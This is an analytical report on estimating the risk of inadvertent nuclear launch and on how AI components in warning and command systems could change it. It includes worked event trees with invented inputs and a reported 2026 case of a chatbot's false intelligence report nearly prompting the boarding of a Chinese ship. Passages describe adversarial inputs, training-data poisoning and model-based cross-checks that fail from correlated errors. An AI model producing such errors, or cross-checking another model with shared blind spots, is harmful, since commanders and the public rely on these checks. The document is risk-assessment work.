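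Barrett and colleagues assumed that a false alarm cannot lead to a launch while forces are off alert, so if two countries each take their forces off alert half the time, the risk falls by about half. Pavel Podvig, the analyst who proposed these stand-downs, wanted them to be covert so that an attacker could never be sure of finding forces off alert. If one side learned to detect them, it might be tempted to strike first.

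Terrorism added little to the rate of false warnings that reach national leaders. The median rate was 0.01 per year from ordinary faults and 0.0006 from terrorist attacks. The most influential uncertainties were the decision times, the number of second-level alarms, the share of apparent attacks that seem to come from submarines, and the probability that leaders launch. AI could plausibly affect the first two, and perhaps the last.

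### Why fewer alarms barely lower the estimate

In Barrett and colleagues' model, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the risk because of how they estimated the probability of promotion, the step from a second-level alarm to a Missile Attack Conference. They assumed that essentially no alarm had ever been promoted. With a uniform prior, this gives a mean promotion probability of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of second-level alarms to date.

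A simplified version of the calm branch, using averages, shows the effect. Suppose each country has six second-level alarms in seven years, as NORAD did, or 1.7 per year for the two together. Over the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 they would have had about 63. The mean promotion probability is then 1/65, or 1.5 percent, and leaders launch on a third of the promoted alarms:

1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009 per year

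This is close to the published difference of 0.01 between the two means. If alarms had always been half as common, the countries would have 32 uneventful alarms to learn from, the promotion probability would double to about 3 percent, and the yearly risk would fall by only 3 percent. Even if alarms had been one-tenth as common, the estimate would fall by only about 22 percent. The full model is more complex and its figures will differ from these, but Barrett and colleagues report the same pattern, and it is stronger in the base case than in the crisis-only case.

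This flattening reflects what the analyst knows, not how the command system behaves. If operators promote a fixed share of alarms, halving the alarms halves the true risk, whatever the analyst can prove. Barrett and colleagues also varied the alarm rate over the whole period since 1975. If software began filtering out false tracks today, the old record of uneventful alarms would remain, and the estimate would fall in proportion to the alarm rate, as long as operators treated the remaining alarms as they had treated earlier ones. If the software changed which alarms reached operators, or how convincing those alarms looked, the old record would be poor evidence and n would have to restart near zero.

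Another weakness is the treatment of the 1995 rocket incident. Barrett and colleagues classify it as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference, which makes it a promoted alarm. Counting it as one promotion among the 63 would double both the mean promotion probability, from 1/65 to 2/65, and the calm branch of the estimate.

### Checking the model against history

Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war would be grounds to reject, at the 95 percent level, any model with a mean above 0.08 such wars per year. Their own model's mean is well below that. At a constant rate of 0.02 per year, the chance of 37 years without a launch is about 48 percent, so the model is consistent with the record.

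The test is weak because it has no lower limit, so a model that put the risk at one in a million would pass more easily than one with a higher estimate. Barrett and colleagues conceded that many readers would consider even an 8 percent cutoff too high to be useful, and thought it more productive to check individual inputs as new data appear. Adding the years to 2026 lowers the cutoff only to about 6 percent.

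They were also unsure whether the total was too high or too low. It may be too high because uniform distributions probably overstate some failure probabilities and the estimated frequency of crises draws mostly on the Cold War. It may be too low because the tree omits many ways for the system to fail. Barrett's 2016 paper added two more routes to an inadvertent war: a conventional conflict near Russia that escalates past a threshold nobody recognized, and a false indication of attack in "Dead Hand", a Russian automated system that can allow a launch without real-time orders from national leaders.

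### Estimates that do not start from false alarms

In 2008, Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who has long argued for applying PRA to nuclear deterrence, estimated the rate of full-scale war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He multiplied four numbers: the rate of events that could start such a crisis, the chance that one does, the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this grows into full-scale war. Baum and colleagues report that he took the first two from history, at 0.06 per year and 0.33, and gave each of the others a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The product is 0.0002 to 0.005 per year. In a later account, Hellman gives his 2008 range for the chance that a weapon is used as 0.01 to 0.5, which would lower the bottom of the result to 0.00002 per year.

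Hellman has since made a simpler argument in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), a submission to a National Academies study. He reasons that an annual risk of 10 percent is almost surely too high, since the chance of surviving 60 years at that rate is less than one in 500. He considers 0.1 percent too low because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. This leaves 1 percent per year as his estimate to the nearest power of ten, with a range from roughly 0.3 to 3 percent.

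The upper limit is sound, but the lower one is less well supported. Hellman defends it in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a book chapter from about 2021, by arguing that 1,000 years at the historical rate would include about 15 major crises, at least one of which would probably end in nuclear war. This argument depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security advisor, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. The chance of surviving 15 such crises is about 0.2 percent with Kennedy's lower figure and 86 percent with Bundy's. At one crisis every 66 years, the yearly risk is at least 0.5 percent on Kennedy's odds and 0.015 percent on Bundy's, and Bundy's figure is well below Hellman's lower limit.

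Surveys provide little independent evidence. Hellman reports that he informally polled about 1,000 people over ten years, and the vast majority agreed that 10 percent is too high and 0.1 percent too low. This shows that his bounds are intuitive, but few of those people can have had relevant evidence. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar surveyed national security experts on the likelihood of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The most common answer was around 5 percent, and 79 percent of respondents expected terrorists to be responsible. Barrett and colleagues used this survey only for the terrorism part of their tree, and suspected that the questionnaire's design had led to higher answers. Neither Hellman nor Lugar asked specialists how likely a mistaken launch is.

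### Fourteen scenarios and no number

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war between states. Their model has 14 scenarios in two groups. In six of them, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first, after a crisis, a proxy war or a direct conventional war has escalated by intention or by mistake. The other eight begin with a false belief that a nuclear attack has started. The cause might be a technical glitch, a human error or a military exercise, or it might be a real nuclear explosion set off by accident, by terrorists or without authority. The total rate is

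λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

where λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, λ_F is the rate of false beliefs of attack, and each P is the chance that such an event leads to a launch. Inadvertent launches, as Barrett and colleagues define them, fall under the second term.

The paper also lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, from the Cuban crisis to the mistaken missile alert in Hawaii. The list gives some idea of how often dangerous situations arise, but deriving a probability from it requires judging how close each one came to war, and specialists disagree about that. According to one account, the captain of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges in 1962 ordered a nuclear torpedo readied, but according to another, the crew never came close to firing it. Hellman considers a figure of about 25 percent reasonable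 for that incident if the first account is right. Baum and colleagues declined to estimate any probabilities because the estimates would require considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Event counted | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh | two overlapping false alarms in the American system | 0.00005 at most |
| Barrett and colleagues, crisis only | inadvertent launch by the United States or Russia | median 0.003, mean 0.01 |
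| Barrett and colleagues, base case | inadvertent launch by the United States or Russia | median 0.009, mean 0.02 |
| Hellman, 2008 formula | full-scale war from a crisis like that of 1962 | 0.0002 to 0.005 |
| Hellman, later argument | full-scale nuclear war from any cause | 0.003 to 0.03 |

Marsh's estimate is the lowest because it requires independent faults to coincide in peacetime. Barrett and colleagues used the same alarm counts but estimated a risk more than 100 times as high. In their model, a single alarm in one country can lead to nuclear war if people escalate it and leaders act on it, and they had no data to justify assigning either step a low probability.

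Hellman's 1 percent is close to the base-case median of Barrett and colleagues, who noted the similarity. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from Hellman's work, so the two estimates are not independent. Hellman's figure also covers deliberate war and escalation, so it ought to be clearly higher than an estimate for mistakes alone.

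The model of Barrett and colleagues is a reasonable starting point for an AI assessment that needs a baseline, since it is the only one here that includes the parts AI would change: alarm rates, resolution times, promotion and the launch decision. The calculation should include the model's 90 percent range, because the median alone would hide how much of the result comes from priors on decisions that leaders have almost never had to make.

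### How far to trust the numbers

Congress asked the National Academies to examine methods of this kind. Their report finds a fundamental lack of direct evidence about nuclear war and warns that a specific figure for the overall risk "may have little or no policy relevance". Unlike earthquakes, governments respond to perceived risks by changing their forces and policies, and their adversaries react in turn. Experts even disagree about whether some factors, such as missile defenses, make nuclear war more or less likely. The report describes Hellman's order-of-magnitude method as worth further study but not yet widely tested.

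Hellman answers that even a crude estimate can show whether the risk is acceptable. A risk of one in 100 million per year, which he compares to that of an extinction-level asteroid, would be acceptable, while 1 percent per year would give a child born today a less than even chance of surviving nuclear war. His argument is persuasive if the evidence rules out the low values, and Bundy's odds show how much that depends on judgment about a single crisis.

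The National Academies see more promise in narrower questions about a country's own systems, such as whether the communications in its command system work as intended. Engineers can often test these, and a fault tree can show where better evidence would help most. One such question is whether an AI component makes a false alarm more likely. But the National Academies also point out that comparing risks usually requires an absolute value to start from. For example, an analyst might show that a component raises the chance of a mistaken launch by a tenth, but across the base-case range that increase could be anywhere from one chance in 50,000 per year to one in 140.

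## How could AI components create or prevent accidents?

An AI component changes the risk of a mistaken launch by changing one or more inputs to the accident tree, and it can lower one input while raising another. For example, software that removes half of all false tracks might make the remaining ones more convincing. The table follows the warning chain and ends with intelligence analysis, which is outside that chain.

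| Step | What could go wrong | What could improve | Input affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | false detections on unfamiliar signals, missed attacks, tampering | fewer false tracks, earlier detection | alarm rate, decision time |
| Corroboration | one model behind several sources | comparisons that expose a faulty feed | share of false alarms that both sensor families confirm |
| Resolution | wrong answers, too little time to check them | faster explanation of ambiguous signals | resolution time |
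| Briefing leaders | estimates that lose their uncertainty | more minutes to weigh the evidence | promotion and launch probabilities |
| Sending orders | fewer people who can question an order | messages that get through damaged networks | chance of a launch nobody ordered |
| Maintenance | faulty parts that pass inspection | repairs before parts fail | alarms from equipment faults |
| Intelligence | invented or misread reports | faster analysis of more material | frequency of crises, readiness to believe an alarm |

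### False and missed detections

A machine-learning detector learns to recognize missiles from examples, so it is least reliable on signals unlike those examples. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that little data from nuclear crises exists, which makes a model more likely to miss or misinterpret signals during a crisis. Crises also change the signals, as forces disperse, exercise and fly in unusual places. The detector's errors may therefore be concentrated in crises, when leaders are most ready to believe them. Since crises account for much of the risk in Barrett and colleagues' model, a low error rate in peacetime is weak evidence of safety.

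Older software, which follows hand-written rules, also often does badly in novel situations (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*). In September 1983 the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles and reported that the United States had launched five. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack, because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new and little tested.

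Machine learning makes software harder to understand. Engineers can, in principle, trace a conventional program from input to output, but Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the rules in an advanced learned model consist of a vast number of parameters that people generally cannot interpret. Petrov's reasons for doubt came from outside the software, and an officer could doubt a learned model on the same grounds, but finding the fault afterward to prevent a recurrence would be harder.

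A better detector can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, whereas changing an existing detector's threshold reduces one and increases the other. The accident tree covers mistaken launches, so it has no branch for missed attacks, but they can add to the risk indirectly. Late detection leaves leaders less time to decide, and leaders who expect to miss an attack may accept weaker evidence before launching. Horowitz and colleagues expect the countries most worried about their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation.

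An adversary could also cause errors on purpose. Horowitz and colleagues describe two general weaknesses of neural networks. False inputs can lead a network to a wrong answer with high confidence, a problem for which they knew of no full solution in 2019. Corrupted training data can also teach a network the wrong pattern. A model of random failures does not fit deliberate interference, because the attacker chooses the moment and may interfere with several sensors at once.

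### Sources that stop being independent

The two-sensor rule protects leaders from false alarms only if false satellite and radar reports rarely occur together. If a single model processes both feeds, one error in the model can produce both false reports. More false alarms can then pass the rule even if the model makes each source more accurate. For example, if the model halves the rate of false satellite reports but triples the chance that a false radar report accompanies each one, false alarms that pass the rule become 50% more common.

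Sources can lose their independence in ways that are harder to notice. Two warning centers might use separate programs built on the same underlying model, and therefore make the same mistakes. Or a language model might summarize an intelligence report, and a second tool might then count the summary and the original as two separate reports. An analyst who looked only at the list of sources would miss both problems.

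Lin makes a similar argument about the training tape that caused the 1979 false alarm. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data a real attack would produce, so an AI that combined all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have treated the tape as an attack. Recognizing the mistake required someone who could look beyond the sensor data. Lin worries that the AI's answer would also have given leaders false confidence.

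This argument is convincing for software that receives only the data in the warning center's computers. In 1979, however, the sensor sites saw no launch on their own displays. Software that compared the sites' original data with the center's picture could have exposed the mismatch quickly. This independent check could be lost unintentionally if the sites took their displays from the same fusion software as the warning center, because their staff would then confirm the error when the center phoned.

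### Less time to check, or more

Earlier detection gives operators more time to explain an alarm, and faster analysis lets them explain it sooner. In Barrett and colleagues' model, faster analysis helps most with apparent submarine attacks on the United States, because operators now fail to explain many of those alarms in time. It helps little with apparent attacks by land-based missiles, because operators already explain nearly all of those alarms. It doesn't help with an apparent attack from a submarine close to Russia, because there is almost no time to decide.

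The model assumes that operators dismiss every false alarm they resolve, but software might quickly confirm one as real. According to Messmer, a key risk of neural networks is that they may give wrong answers that operators have too little time or information to challenge. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, adds to this risk.

Faster analysis may also not give leaders more time. If one country shortens its planning from hours to minutes, its adversary may feel pressure to do the same, and both may then expect their leaders to decide sooner. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. The time saved reduces the risk only if procedures reserve it for checking the evidence.

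### Estimates that lose their uncertainty

Information becomes simpler as it moves toward the president. A sensor operator sees a noisy track, software may turn it into a score, and NORAD reduces it to low or high confidence. Each step can leave out doubts about the estimate.

A confidence score on every alert could preserve some doubt about the warning, but only if the score means what its readers think it means. No country has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles, so every warning of such an attack has been false. A model trained on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events will not account for how rare real attacks are unless its designers correct for this. A score of 99 percent would measure how closely a signal resembles the simulated attacks, but a president would probably take it as the chance that missiles are coming.

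People also drop caveats without AI. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Schneider remembers officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and much harder to see its sources.

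### Orders and maintenance

Once a president has decided to retaliate, AI that routes messages could help the genuine order reach the forces through a damaged network. If the software fails, the order would probably arrive late or not at all, resulting in a failure to retaliate.

Replacing the people who check and carry out orders would be more dangerous. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that each person removed from the chain of command of an autonomous force, nuclear or not, is one fewer who could question or refuse an order. A single compromised node then controls more of the force. Torges suggests borrowing safeguards from nuclear command, such as authenticating orders cryptographically and limiting how much of the force any one node can reach. This pathway remains mostly hypothetical for nuclear weapons, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to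 let a computer make the launch decision.

Maintenance offers the clearest benefit. Software that predicts failures lets crews replace parts just before they break, which could prevent some equipment faults like those that caused the 1980 false alarms. When a prediction is wrong, crews usually either replace a part too early or miss a failure that would have happened without the software too. Lin lists features that make an AI application less risky, including low stakes, time for human review, clear criteria for judging the output, and the ability to isolate the system if it fails. Much maintenance software has all of these features, while a tool that interprets an attack warning during a crisis has almost none.

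### The Chinese ship incident

A language model can misread a document or invent a detail, and the resulting text looks just like a sound finding. On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that an error of this kind had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

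Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that the familiar format apparently made the report look like conventional intelligence.

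The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that the analyst had used AI, and found the error. They called the operation off.

This account rests on four anonymous sources. According to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described the preparations to board. One of those two and a third person said that aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and Ynet notes that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating points out that CNN also did not report exactly how the analyst reached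 the conclusion or how officials discovered the error.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which oversees forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

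The story led three senior Democratic senators to formally request an investigation. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access. They also asked whether the military had failed to disclose other serious errors in AI-assisted targeting. Their letter cites press coverage and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, so it does not confirm what happened.

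The letter also mentions reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran, where a missile hit an elementary school. The cause is disputed, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who attribute the strike to human error. A fault tree can include both accounts, since people may leave old data in a database and software may then pass it on.

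If CNN's account is right, the ship incident forms this chain, with capitals marking the path that events took:

```
Chatbot misidentifies the cargo
└─ Does the analyst catch the error?
   ├─ yes → no false report
   └─ NO → Does anyone catch it before the report circulates?
      ├─ yes → correction
      └─ NO → Do recipients catch it before forces move?
         ├─ yes → no operation
         └─ NO → Do officials catch it before the boarding?
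            ├─ YES → operation called off
            └─ no → US forces board a Chinese ship
```

The last check stopped the chain of events, but it is unclear whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer or whether anyone else was supposed to review the report before it circulated. Schuler notes CNN's finding that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Missing and failed safeguards need different repairs, even though they lead to the same branch of the event tree.

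Officials also had time for a final check and could postpone a boarding, probably with little harm. An attack warning may leave only minutes to respond, so the success of this check is weak evidence that a similar one would work in a warning center.

The incident was still several steps from nuclear war. US forces would have had to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to let the clash escalate. The claim that it "almost started a war" is one person's judgment of how likely those steps were, and it is untested because they didn't happen.

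In the reported incident, an intelligence analyst made the error using a chatbot, and the operation it nearly triggered was conventional. No part of that chain belongs to NC3, so certifying every program in the nuclear command system would not have caught the error. The incident is the closest public example of the indirect influence that Shanahan warned about.

Such an error could still raise the risk of an inadvertent launch by starting a crisis, during which a single unexplained alarm would be much more dangerous. It could also change how officers interpret an alarm. If NORAD still gives intelligence about rising tension as much weight as a sensor report, officers could accept a false intelligence report in place of confirmation from a second sensor.

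### Would AI reduce the risk overall?

Analysts who think AI could reduce risk overall emphasize reliability and time. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has made nuclear power plants and airliners safer, and they expect many uses of automation in nuclear operations to reduce accidents if militaries apply it properly. Messmer argues that more time for decisions could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, because nuclear crises typically involve stress and short deadlines. Agahi thinks AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information. Lin adds that AI could strengthen human control by helping to restrict access to the weapons. All of these arguments depend on careful use. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

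The comparison with airliners is limited because they fly in fairly predictable conditions and engineers learn from an enormous number of flights, whereas nuclear crises are rare and differ from one another. Messmer points out that even in conventional war, the American Patriot air-defense system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were involved.

People who expect AI to reduce safety overall doubt that militaries will take enough care. Slovic and Lin argue that AI can amplify people's existing blind spots, so an accident requires neither superintelligence nor malice. Shen Yi, a Chinese specialist interviewed about the ship in Feng's (2026) *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, sees the danger in putting speed before verification. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews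 Are Critical* warns that countries are adding AI before they have the safety frameworks to manage it, and calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its systems.

Published opinion seems to lean toward this side. Lin searched for work since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons, and most of the several hundred results were negative. Lin used a chatbot for the search and excluded the US military's own views, so this is only a rough guide to what specialists think.

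Whether the optimists or the pessimists are right depends partly on which alarms the software would remove. In calm periods, operators already dismiss nearly all false alarms, and the danger comes from the few that get past several safeguards. Software could eliminate most routine alarms but barely reduce this danger, while a small loss of independence between sensors could increase it. This supports the pessimists' view of software that combines every source into one picture, but the optimists have the better case on maintenance and on tools that help explain an alarm while the sensor sites keep their own displays.

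Routine alarms matter more in a crisis, because one that nobody explains in time can reach the president. Software that removed or explained those alarms would improve safety, but it would have to work during crises, for which its designers have the least data.

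## What does an assessment look like with numbers in it?

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes an event tree for AI in nuclear command but assigns no probabilities to its branches. The initiating event is a hallucination, in which an AI system reports threat data that match nothing real. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically, or human operators may catch the error by checking the source data from the early-warning system. If both safeguards fail, the false data become the basis for strike recommendations. The analyst adds the likelihood of this chain to the likelihoods of chains from other initiating events and compares the total with a limit set in advance.

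The example below puts numbers on their tree. Every input is invented. The example also adds two branches because, after a strike recommendation, someone may still explain the alarm before the decision time runs out, or leaders may decide not to launch.

### Case A: independent safeguards

```
AI reports a missile track that is not real (0.5 a year)
└─ Does the cross-check expose it?
   ├─ yes → data corrected
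   └─ NO (0.05) → Do operators catch it in the source data?
      ├─ yes → alarm dismissed
      └─ NO (0.1) → Does anyone explain it in time?
         ├─ yes → alarm dismissed
         └─ NO (0.1) → Do leaders order a launch?
            ├─ no → no launch
            └─ YES (0.01) → inadvertent launch
```

The AI produces a false track every two years. One gets past the cross-check every 40 years, and one gets past the operators as well every 400 years. Every 4,000 years, one reaches the leaders unexplained, and they launch on one in a hundred of those:

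0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000025

This is 2.5 in a million per year, or one launch in 400,000 years, even though the operators miss one error in ten.

### Case B: shared causes

Now suppose that 20 percent of the AI's errors have a cause that also defeats the cross-check, perhaps because one model processes both feeds. The cross-check fails on all of those errors and on 5 percent of the rest, so its failure probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. Suppose also that the operators have come to trust the machine and now miss 40 percent of the errors that reach them.

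| Invented input | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| False AI tracks per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross-check fails | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Operators miss the error | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Nobody explains the alarm in time | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leaders order a launch | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Launches per million years** | **2.5** | **48** |

The risk is about 19 times higher, although the AI's accuracy is unchanged, so testing the AI alone could not reveal the difference.

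Some evidence on the 20 percent figure comes from language models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same true-or-false claims and measured how often two of them accepted the same false one. If the two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

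If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time when their errors are independent. If the first model makes every error the second makes, both accept it 5 percent of the time, which is ten times as often with the same individual error rates.

When both error rates equal p, the formula gives a probability of p + ρ(1 − p) that the second model repeats an error of the first. For p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, this is 0.24, as in case B. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.25 between the models' answers and 0.28 between readings of their internal activations. The invented value of 0.2 is therefore slightly optimistic for a language model that checks another language model. With a correlation of 0.25, the cross-check in case B would fail 29 percent of the time, raising the risk from 48 to 58 in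 a million.

Buying the second model from another developer may not solve the problem. In the same experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim. Polling more models can also fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 percent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Checking a satellite with a radar should work better than pairing two models because the radar relies on different physics, but no public data show how much better.

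### Setting the benefit against the added risk

So far the tree includes only accidents that AI would cause. Suppose existing false alarms carry a baseline risk of 100 in a million per year, which is lower than most published estimates, and AI halves that risk by filtering out false tracks and helping operators explain the rest.

| Launches per million years | Added by AI errors | Removed by AI | Total |
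|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Case A | 2.5 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Case B | 48 | 50 | 98 |
| Case B, but operators miss 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 110 |

AI clearly lowers the total in case A and barely lowers it in case B. If the operators miss more than about 42 percent of the errors, instead of 40 percent, AI makes an accident more likely.

Aviation engineers make the same kind of comparison for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes simulations that run each close encounter twice, once with the system and once without. The *risk ratio* is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio below 1 means the system prevents more near-collisions than it causes. The equivalent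 ratio for AI is 0.53 in case A, 0.98 in case B and 1.10 if operators miss half of the errors.

For two aircraft with TCAS over Europe, the risk ratio was 0.02 when both pilots followed the advice and 0.23 when one did not respond. For a remotely piloted drone, the ratio rose steeply once the response took longer than 10 to 15 seconds, and with long enough delays the system could add more risk than it removed. The results depended on pilots as much as on software. The designers had assumed that a pilot told to climb would start within five seconds and reach a set rate. In eight months of records from the Boston area, 13 percent of responses to climb advisories met that standard, and in 24 percent the pilot moved the opposite way, sometimes because the other aircraft was already in sight.

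The method can be applied to nuclear command, but with much less data. The aviation simulations draw their encounters from thousands of hours of radar recordings, and engineers can compare the results with a long record of flights. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. For nuclear warning, the public record contains six second-level alarms. The human problem is also partly reversed. A pilot who ignores TCAS usually loses protection, whereas in case B the danger comes from operators who trust the machine, so training that rewards compliance would increase the danger.

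### The launch decision mostly cancels out

The launch probability has the least evidence behind it of any input, but it may not affect whether AI helps. If the baseline is 100 in a million and leaders launch on one unexplained alarm in a hundred, then 0.01 such alarms reach them each year without AI. In case B, AI removes 0.005 alarms a year and adds 0.0048. Multiplying both numbers by the same launch probability changes the size of the difference between them but not which is larger.

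This result depends on leaders treating both kinds of alarm alike. If they were 5 percent more likely to launch on an alarm backed by an AI system, the added risk in case B would be 50.4 in a million, more than the 50 removed. A high confidence score on a false track could easily have an effect of that size.

Both sides of the comparison must also use the same assumptions about leaders. Suppose an analyst took the baseline from Barrett and colleagues' base-case median, 9,000 in a million, and left the rest of case B alone. Halving that baseline would remove 4,500 in a million, and AI would appear to prevent 94 times as much risk as it adds. But their model assumes leaders launch on a third of convincing false warnings, even in calm periods, while case B assumes one in a hundred. With a launch probability of one in three, the AI errors in case B would add 1,600 in a million, and AI would prevent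 less than three times as much risk as it adds.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

The next table starts from case B, where AI lowers total risk by 2 in a million. It varies one input at a time across an invented range and shows the resulting change in total risk. A plus sign means AI makes an accident more likely.

| Input | Invented range | Change at low end | Change at high end |
|---|---|---|---|
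| False AI tracks per year | 0.1 to 2.5 | −40 | +190 |
| Share of AI errors that also defeat the cross-check | 0 to 0.5 | −40 | +55 |
| Operators miss the error | 0.1 to 0.7 | −38 | +34 |
| Nobody explains the AI's false alarm in time | 0.03 to 0.3 | −36 | +94 |
| Share of the baseline risk that AI removes | 0.1 to 0.8 | +38 | −32 |
| Existing false alarms that reach leaders, per year | 0.001 to 0.1 | +43 | −452 |
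| Leaders order a launch, on either kind of alarm | 0.001 to 0.5 | −0.2 | −100 |

Six of the seven inputs can each reverse the direction of the effect. The seventh, the launch probability, changes only its size, by a factor of 500. Two of the six, the share of the baseline that AI removes and the number of existing alarms that reach leaders, are unrelated to AI errors, so an assessment that examined only software failures would miss them.

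Monte Carlo sampling varies all the inputs together. Suppose the analyst uses lognormal distributions for the two yearly rates and for the chance that nobody explains the alarm, with 90 percent of values inside the ranges above, and uniform distributions for the rest. AI then raises the total risk in about half of the draws. The risk it adds ranges from roughly one-thirtieth to thirty times the risk it removes. Even if the tree describes the system perfectly, an analyst with these inputs cannot say whether AI makes a mistaken launch more or less likely.

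If the cross-check and the operators are fixed at their case A values and the other ranges stay as wide as before, the share of draws in which AI does harm falls to about 7 percent. A designer who could show that the safeguards were independent would therefore have a fairly strong argument, even while knowing little about the false-alarm rate or the baseline.

These draws treat the inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and that most current models of AI risk assume independence with little justification. In nuclear command, the obvious source of correlation is a crisis, which could raise several inputs at once. Suppose a crisis prevails 1 percent of the time, and during it the AI produces false tracks ten times as often and leaders launch on half of the unexplained alarms, compared with one in 200 at other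 times. The yearly averages are still 0.5 false tracks and a launch probability of about 0.01, as in the tree. But the added risk is five times as high, because false tracks are more frequent when leaders are most likely to act on them. In case B it would rise from 48 to more than 240 in a million. Multiplying yearly averages misses this increase, so a serious assessment would build separate trees for calm and crisis, as Barrett and colleagues did.

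### What holds without trusted inputs

Barrett and colleagues advised readers to give less weight to their model's specific outputs than to its ranges and overall trends. That advice applies more strongly here because the inputs are invented. The example is not evidence that AI would add 48 launches per million years, or that real command systems resemble case B more than case A.

Some results depend only on the structure of the tree. If a shared cause lets 20 percent of AI errors defeat the cross-check, making the cross-check perfect against all other errors lowers its failure rate only from 0.24 to 0.20, and the added risk from 48 to 40 in a million. Separating the data feeds removes the shared cause and lowers the added risk to 10 in a million. Retraining the operators to bring their miss rate back to 0.1 lowers it to 12. Separating the feeds reduces risk more than improving the cross-check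 does, whatever the false-track rate or launch probability. Its narrow advantage over retraining, however, depends on the invented values for the cross-check and the operators.

The tree also shows that evaluators would need to measure the AI's rate of false tracks on crisis-like data, the share of its errors that the cross-check repeats, and the share that operators miss. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing in realistic conditions, including with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. To estimate the software's benefit, evaluators would also need to know how many alarms it would have stopped among those that now get past several safeguards.

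The precision these measurements need depends on the design. In case B, the added and removed risks differ by only 4 percent, and no plausible test program could measure either one that well. In case A, the removed risk is 20 times the added risk, so even estimates off by a factor of four would show correctly which is larger. Evaluators could therefore aim to establish a wide margin between the two risks and treat any design without one as unproven.

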